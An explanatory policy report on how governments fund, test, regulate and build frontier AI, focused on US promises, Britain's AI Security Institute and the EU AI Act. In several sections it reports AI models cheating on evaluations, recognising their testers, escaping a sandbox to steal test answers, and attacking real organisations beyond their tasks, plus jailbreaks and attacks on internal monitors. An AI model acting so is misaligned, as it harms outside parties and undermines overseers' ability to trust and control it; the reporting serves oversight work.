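# Governments as funders, regulators and developers of advanced AI, and what each role does to the oversight of superintelligence projects

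## The roles a government can play, and what oversight requires

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence project is an organised effort, private or public, that aims to build such a system or could plausibly do so. Governments can fund these projects, buy their products, own shares in the companies, write the rules, test the models, or build the system themselves. Oversight is the ability of someone other than the builder to see, understand, correct and stop what a project does. Each role affects oversight because it changes what a government can learn about a project and how free it is to interfere.

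Private companies develop most advanced AI. Organisations that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are usually called AI labs; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), notes that, as far as the public knows, no national government or international body runs its own frontier project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work.) According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), private labs in the United States believe they are about to develop superintelligence, and they could be right. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, quote a recent call for standards in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman use the phrase "as we approach superintelligence".

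If such a project goes badly wrong, most of the people it hurts will have had no part in it. Investors and staff accept the risk in return for money, but the owner of a computer system that an AI breaks into has not agreed to any risk. Small cases have already happened. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*).

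Courts normally deal with harm to outsiders by making the responsible company pay. That works when money can repair the damage and the company has enough of it. Sitaraman and Pascal point out in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the heads of leading labs have warned of catastrophic and even existential risks while continuing to build as quickly as possible. Nobody could collect damages for a catastrophe on that scale, which is the basic reason to have someone check the labs' work beforehand. Most of the people at risk also live outside the country that hosts the labs. Bostrom puts the US share of world population at about 4.2%, so even an excellent American regulator would answer to a small fraction of those exposed.

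### Six roles

Government involvement takes six main forms. One government can hold several of them at once, and most large governments do.

| Role | How it works | What the government gains | What interest it acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Gives grants, subsidies or computing time | Conditions on the money, and reports from those who take it | It wants the work it paid for to succeed |
| Customer | Buys AI services under contract | Contract terms, and the threat to buy elsewhere | It wants a capable product with few limits on its use |
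| Shareholder | Owns part of a company | A share of profits, and votes if the shares carry them | It wants the company to grow in value |
| Regulator | Sets binding rules and penalises breaches | A legal right to information, and sometimes a veto | It wants to avoid blame, both for accidents and for driving industry away |
| Convener or tester | Brings researchers together and examines models by agreement | An early look at models, and staff who understand them | It wants to stay on good terms with the labs |
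| Developer | Trains its own models, or directs contractors who do | The system itself | It wants its own project to finish, and to finish first |

A funder or a customer has leverage only while the other side wants the money. A university group that lives on public grants will accept reporting rules that a company with rich private investors can refuse. A government can also become dependent on its supplier. If all its offices rely on one company's model, it can't easily threaten to switch. Soft nationalisation usually means that a state increases its control over private labs through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses a broader definition that includes equity stakes, subsidies and the allocation of compute (the specialised chips and computing time that AI models need). He argues that the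 nationalisation of AI has already begun by that definition.

The roles of shareholder and regulator conflict most obviously. Kalash warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may investigate it less aggressively or hesitate to impose liability on it. He thinks no government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless it puts firm institutional barriers between these roles. He proposes placing any shares in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with voting rights capped or suspended. That would protect the regulator's independence, but shares without votes give the state money and very little say over what the company builds. A related conflict, the dual mandate, arises when one public body has a duty both to promote a technology and to regulate it.

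Pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the lab offers it to users, can be done under a voluntary agreement or a legal duty. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester depends on the lab's goodwill because the lab can narrow or end its access, and the tester knows this when it writes up a bad result. However, engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine them, so a tester without legal powers may learn things that a regulator with a subpoena does not.

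A government that develops AI gains more than one that only funds or regulates it. It holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and therefore has the model itself. It also gains skilled staff. Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to run its own data centres and build its own models alongside the private ones, and to regulate the private industry like a public utility. They argue this partly because staff who build AI systems for the government can also judge what private firms try to sell it. They blame years of contracting out for the loss of this ability, and give the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website as an example of the result.

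Others argue that governments should not build advanced AI themselves. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, proposes that the state act as a referee rather than the main player and set up controlled settings for testing new tools. Adam Thierer goes further in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejecting central management as well as state ownership. He observes that calls for political control have accompanied every major technological revolution. Bostrom questions the common assumption that a government project would be more representative than a private one. He argues that a nationalised American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership and influence, and he doubts that even Americans could count on keeping democratic control of it.

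These writers are partly answering different questions. Sitaraman and Pascal worry about a state that knows too little to judge the companies, Khanna about one that takes part in the work it should be overseeing, and Bostrom about who controls the state. Comparing the roles requires considering each of these worries separately.

### Five questions about any overseer

1. Can the overseer see what the project is building? This is access to information. It covers training plans, test results, accidents and models in use inside the lab as well as products on sale. An overseer who examines only released products finds out late.
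2. Can the overseer understand what it sees? This is expertise. It takes people who have trained and tested large models themselves, and who can tell whether a system really pursues the aims its builders intend (the problem of alignment) or only appears to. With superintelligence the question gets harder, because by definition the system outperforms its examiners.
3. Can the overseer stop the project? A power to forbid the sale of a model is weaker than a power to halt its training, since a lab can go on using an unreleased model for its own research. Speed matters too. An order that takes a year to survive the courts may arrive after the event.
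4. Is the overseer independent of the builder? One test is what the overseer itself would lose, in money, prestige or military advantage, if the project stopped. Another is whether the builder can dismiss it, starve it of funds or shut it out.
5. Who holds the overseer to account? Somebody has to be able to question its decisions and overrule or replace it: a court, a legislature, and in the end voters, who need to know enough to judge.

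When a government changes role, it can improve one part of oversight and weaken another. In an invented example, a country has a single private lab and a safety regulator that can forbid the release of a model. The regulator complains that the lab sends it summaries but withholds the raw test results, so parliament buys the lab. Officials now work in the building and read every result the same day, and the minister can halt a training run. The government has far better access than before and, on paper, more power to stop the work. But the minister has promised the country a working system before the next election, and she also appoints the head of the regulator. When a test goes badly, she decides whether it matters, even though she has the most to lose from a delay. If she then classifies the results, parliament cannot find out that she decided wrongly.

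The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a precedent for the secrecy in that example. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Bostrom writes that Harry Truman, then vice-president, was unaware of it until after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

Real governments are less unified than the invented one. One agency may want to buy a model that another wants to restrict. This disagreement can help oversight because it gives officials reasons to check each other's claims, but it helps much less if both agencies answer to one leader who has already decided the matter.

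### Two early views

In an early paper, *Accelerating AI*, the Northwestern University law professor McGinnis (2010) preferred public funding of AI to prohibition or heavy regulation. He argued that if the United States gave up the technology alone, less scrupulous states would have more reason to pursue it. He expected a worldwide ban to fail because nobody could verify it. Nuclear weapons require large facilities and can be built in only a few ways, but he thought there were many routes to powerful AI and that the research "can be done in a garage". For the same reason, a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. He also believed that a machine indifferent to human welfare was a more likely problem than a malevolent one, and easier to fix, since programmers could make it give weight to human values. He therefore wanted the state to support "friendly AI", which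 would not use its autonomy to endanger people.

On the second of the five questions, McGinnis wrote that government lacked the knowledge to set clear requirements for a friendly AI project, or to define the end state well enough to offer a prize for reaching it. He proposed grants modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the US funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He later returned to the idea in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, where he also proposed giving green cards to computer scientists after a security check.

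Peer review is a sensible way to make up for what government officials don't know, but it only covers labs that apply for grants, and today's leading labs raise their money elsewhere.

Four years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what states would do if they saw a project close to success. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies were not then looking very hard, but he expected them to start watching the people and groups involved once prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be near. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress, and might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. He thought an agency might need to watch only the few best-resourced projects to keep track of the leading one. Preventing all unauthorised work would mean watching a great many small groups and individuals, because AI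 research needed only a personal computer.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, found Bostrom's passage politically naive. Bostrom had pictured the state as separate from the technology firms and expected it to notice them some day. Carrigan objected that the firms were already closely tied to national security.

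Both early writers also assumed that the work was cheap and easy to hide. But frontier training needs so much hardware that, as Sitaraman and Pascal note, only a few companies can pay for the computing infrastructure. This weakens McGinnis's case against regulation a good deal, at least for the leading projects, because a regulator can find a large data centre. It also makes the easier of Bostrom's two tasks easier. Bostrom has since moved away from preferring state takeover. In the 2025 paper, he favours companies with shareholders all over the world, under government rules, and wants host governments to promise not to nationalise them.

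### The position in late 2026

In the United States, home to most of the leading labs, the government has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen objected that the document has each company's board oversee its own audits and names no public body that labs must report to or that could punish them. Within a week Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The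 force began work with a 120-day deadline and told labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

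Outside auditors should improve access and expertise, but their independence is more doubtful when the company hires them. The task force's purpose is also divided. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, describes its job as securing American leadership in the AI race and protecting the public's interests. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work if government takes part. Officials would first have to agree among themselves, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force must reconcile fiercely divided Cabinet factions.

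Three bills before Congress would replace AI companies' promises with legal requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models become more capable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only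 after 18 months, which Hashim considers the draft's biggest problem.

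## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing, funding and convening without the power to compel

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and its task is to help ministers understand the risks of advanced AI. It tests models, funds outside research and brings scientists and governments together, but it can't order a lab to do anything. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), AISI "is not a regulator", and Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

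The institute is strongest on expertise. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By early 2026 it counted more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it attracted them despite paying less than private firms. McGinnis argued in 2010 that government knew too little about AI to set requirements for a project. Britain now employs people who could probably write such requirements, but it hasn't given them the authority to do so.

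### Access by agreement

In the winter of 2023–24, AISI started testing models before their release, under voluntary arrangements with each lab. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. The lab decides which version the testers get and how early they get it.

Labs have given AISI considerable access on these terms. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later AISI checked an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model was pursuing aims its builders had not intended. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier labs' internal monitors, which watch the labs' own AI systems and are not visible to customers.

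In return, a lab gets skilled people trying to break its product before criminals do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm. A jailbreak is a method of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on almost any forbidden request. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of such tests. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, its testers had once found universal jailbreaks in minutes and now needed longer, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Two months later the institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended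 systems.

When the government launched the Trends Report, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said this work was meant to help developers "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used" (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The lab then decides whether to fix them and whether to delay the release to do so.

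### One evaluation, step by step

The institute's test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, published on 1 December 2026, shows what access by agreement can produce. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a mock computer network that people or AI systems can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. A model therefore had to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know they had left.

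The testers' most valuable access was to three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A model with working safeguards may refuse to attack a network, and the tester then learns very little about what it could do for someone who had found a jailbreak or stolen the weights.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, served as the control and failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with no human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing time.

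Those last figures come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also describes the test's limits. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly models are improving than of how easily one could break into a particular firm. Still, models improved a lot in eight months, going from breaking into a poorly defended network to breaking into a hardened one.

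The most visible response was advice to possible victims. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now. By then the public could already use GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards on. AISI could not have required OpenAI to hold the model back, or to strengthen those safeguards and return for another test. It also could not have required OpenAI to provide the versions without safeguards for testing, and it had no way to test every leading model on the same range at the same time. All three models came from OpenAI, and the institute could say only that it expected to test other labs' models in future.

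### What else the tests have found

Much of the institute's recent work measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, reported the institute's finding that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models can finish reliably had been doubling in length every five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The institute has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 the leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This limits what any overseer can achieve by restricting a closed model, since an open model with similar ability may be freely available half a year later and nobody can recall it.

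Other results cast doubt on the tests themselves. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that models score higher when testers allow them more computing time, so a test with a low limit will understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model. When the institute placed an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment, the agent identified the organisation running the test and one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

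A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. An institute with a hundred specialists is much better placed to notice this than an ordinary ministry, but it may still lack a test that works on such a model.

### An accident at the institute

In the summer of 2026, AISI caused an incident of its own during a cyber evaluation. It had given AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have had it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and organisations, although this was not part of their task. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that others will install.

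AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations while they run and redesign the tests. By 1 October it had made these changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The episode raises the question of who holds the institute itself to account. Narayan told Parliament about it on 7 September, in the same statement as incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave elected politicians a chance to ask questions. But the institute set its own conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them, much as a lab does under a voluntary safety policy. It acted quickly and published what it found. A stricter system would have required someone outside the institute to approve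 the restart, especially because the institute's work requires the most dangerous versions of the models.

### Money for alignment research

AISI also funds alignment researchers outside the institute through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced a first group of 60 funded projects. New partners joined the coalition that pays for the programme, bringing the total to £27 million. If the first group received all of that, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a couple of years. The grant holders have had less than a year, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

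The programme resembles the grants McGinnis proposed in 2010. It followed a smaller scheme that offered up to £200,000 for research on how society can withstand the effects of AI and made 20 awards in April 2025.

There is little doubt that alignment research is needed. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It is less clear whether AISI should fund that research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise admire the institute, advise it not to become a research funder because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. Choosing 60 good projects takes up the time of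 the same sort of people who run the tests.

Grants also do little for oversight in the short run, since the leading labs don't depend on them. If a funded project produced a reliable way to check a model's actual goals, the institute would have a better test, but it would still need a lab's permission to use it on an unreleased model.

### Bringing governments and scientists together

The institute coordinates the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on how fast advanced AI is progressing, what risks it poses and where researchers disagree. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, when the technology secretary sent it to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle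 (2025)). Having an outside scientist as chair gives the report some independence from the British government. The report places no duty on anyone, but it is useful because it gives governments the same account of the evidence to argue from.

Other countries have imitated AISI, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten of them, including France and Japan. Several of these bodies use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, as do some independent testers in the United States. Common tools make it easier for one country to check another's results, and they let a small country begin testing without writing all the software itself. The institutes belong to an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared testing practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain can act as an honest broker in such work because AISI does not belong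 to either AI superpower.

The influence of the institute's advice is easier to trace at home. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

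Burnham then set out four principles that he wants to take to the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Humans should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps based inside the labs, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good ends. He said the statement came from conversations with the labs and other leaders and from the institute's advice.

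The prime minister quoted the adviser a day after receiving the letter, so the adviser clearly has influence. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation, and the third is a request for something AISI can't insist on today.

### Does consent make the tester weak?

Critics of voluntary testing argue that the lab can end it at any time, and that fear of this makes the tester lenient with the lab. Events in the autumn of 2026 provided some evidence on both claims.

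In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partner countries, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

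In October, the US government again allowed the companies to share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, the British government confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

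So labs can withdraw access, and they did. A lab could release a model within those seventeen days. Here a foreign government had stepped in, whereas critics usually imagine a lab taking offence at a bad report. A British law would not have removed that problem, because the companies would have faced a legal duty in London and a conflicting request from their home government in Washington, and they would quite possibly have followed the request. But the law would have made refusal an offence with a penalty, which might have led the two governments to negotiate sooner.

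The charge of timidity looks weaker. On 28 September, while the American request still stood, AISI published a finding that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models had. Testers anxious to please OpenAI would have published it at another time. The Zero Energy results and the letter to Burnham also suggest that the institute has not been captured. But this evidence is limited, because outsiders see only what the institute publishes. Labs can also control what testers make public. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator.

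Defenders of the voluntary system reply that consent produces better oversight than compulsion would. A company could meet a legal duty to submit a model by providing only the minimum the law requires, whereas the Zero Energy test and the work on internal monitors both relied on much more than a finished product. Engineers may also be more open with a tester who can't fine them. This is a good argument for continued cooperation but a less persuasive one against having legal powers in reserve, because a regulator can cooperate with a company and still use its powers when the company refuses. It is unclear whether the labs would remain as open with an institute that had such powers, or with one that worked beside a regulator that did.

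### The argument over a law

British governments have moved towards giving AISI statutory powers several times, but in November 2026 it still had none. The campaign group ControlAI wrote in 2025 that the government had already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. The group proposed making it an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

The government came closest to changing this on 19 October 2026, when it put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment as a very broad power for ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those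 that refuse. The power would apply indirectly, because a developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith objected that the government had introduced such a large power at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for Parliament to examine it. That is a fair complaint about accountability, whatever the merits of the power. The clause would also give powers to ministers, not specifically to the Institute, and its purpose is to protect essential services, which is narrower than checking every frontier model before release.

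In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent checks on labs' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wanted controls on how labs use models internally before release, which pre-release testing of a finished product would miss. It said that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what level of risk is acceptable. It also asked the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary work.

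Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no single country could pass such a law. He mainly feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models. Officials also worried that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

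AISI's dependence on the labs, which worries critics, seems to affect ministers more than testers. AISI publishes awkward findings, while the government hesitates to legislate partly because the labs might stop sharing models with AISI.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. She takes this as a sign that regulation already slows access. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The EU's figure is four percentage points higher, and other European rules may account for some of that difference. These figures suggest that a frontier AI law would bring some delays, but they give little support to the fear that the labs would leave Britain.

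Britain could lose early access for testers more easily than access to products. A lab that leaves Britain gives up its sales there, but it loses much less by sending AISI a model a month later or with the safeguards left on. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A law based on that approach would require a company to give British testers access to its models before selling to British customers. It would work only if the labs valued the British market more than the freedom to refuse, and if the US government allowed them to comply.

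## The EU's AI Act: a regulator with statutory powers

The European Union (EU) has given a public body most of the legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. The rules for companies that make large AI models have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. The Act also regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but those rules have little bearing on what frontier labs build.

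### Which models the Act covers

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. According to a briefing by Tech Jack Solutions, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

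Stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. Such a risk arises from these capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

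An Nvidia H100, a chip that many labs have used to train models, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take one chip almost 800 years, or ten thousand chips about a month.

A lab can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not present a systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. It needs that power because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute, so compute is an imperfect measure of capability. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary.

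Labs must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. According to the Act's preamble, labs should know this before development ends, because they allocate computing time in advance. The Office could therefore learn of a frontier model while the lab is still training it. Most outside testers see a model later than that, though a notice gives the Office far less information than a test would.

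### What the labs must do

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the maker of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it and to assess and reduce the risks from its development, sale or use. The maker must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The European Commission stressed in July 2026 that evaluation must happen before a model goes on the EU market. But the maker does the evaluation itself and needs no permit to release the model.

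The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is fairly demanding. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that broke into a company without doing lasting damage might not qualify. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make labs more willing to report doubtful cases.

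A code of practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western labs signed, but Meta did not, as Euronews (2026) reported. Signatories promise to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They send the AI Office a report on each model that covers any use of the model to build or test other models and outlines their plans for developing it over the next six months. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Labs that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

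### The powers in force since August 2026

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers. The Office can first demand documents, such as reports on a model and summaries of its training data. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the Office can examine the model or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the lab to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. A lab may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

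When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the weights, the source code and every level of access that the lab's own employees have. The Commission can also make a lab switch off any logging the lab could use to watch the examiners. OpenAI voluntarily gave Britain's institute models without their cyber safeguards, whereas the Commission could demand the same for any model the Act covers.

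In urgent cases, the Commission can order a lab to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the lab appears at first sight to have broken the Act. These powers mostly cover the supply of models. None expressly lets the Commission tell a lab in California to stop training a model or using one internally.

The maximum fine is 3% of a lab's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. Three per cent of that is about $12 billion, consistent with Christoph's estimate of more than €9 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

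The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. A start-up that has raised billions to build superintelligence but sells nothing yet would therefore risk a fine too small to matter much to its investors.

Staffing is the AI Office's weakest point. The Commission can obtain a model's weights, but for now it may have too few people who know how to examine them. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The British institute's technical team is more than twice as large as that group of 40. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has been expanding the Office and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific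 adviser. It also plans an EU evaluation capacity, which should be working in 2027.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill as much as the British do. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. During those months, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said the Commission would get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began. Anthropic may have agreed partly because it would soon have had little choice. That would support the case for holding legal powers in reserve, but the timing alone can't prove that this was Anthropic's reason.

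### The escapes of summer 2026

Accidents inside the labs soon tested the new regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They had used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (The Next Web). Days later Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). A Meta model also hacked an outside company during a test.

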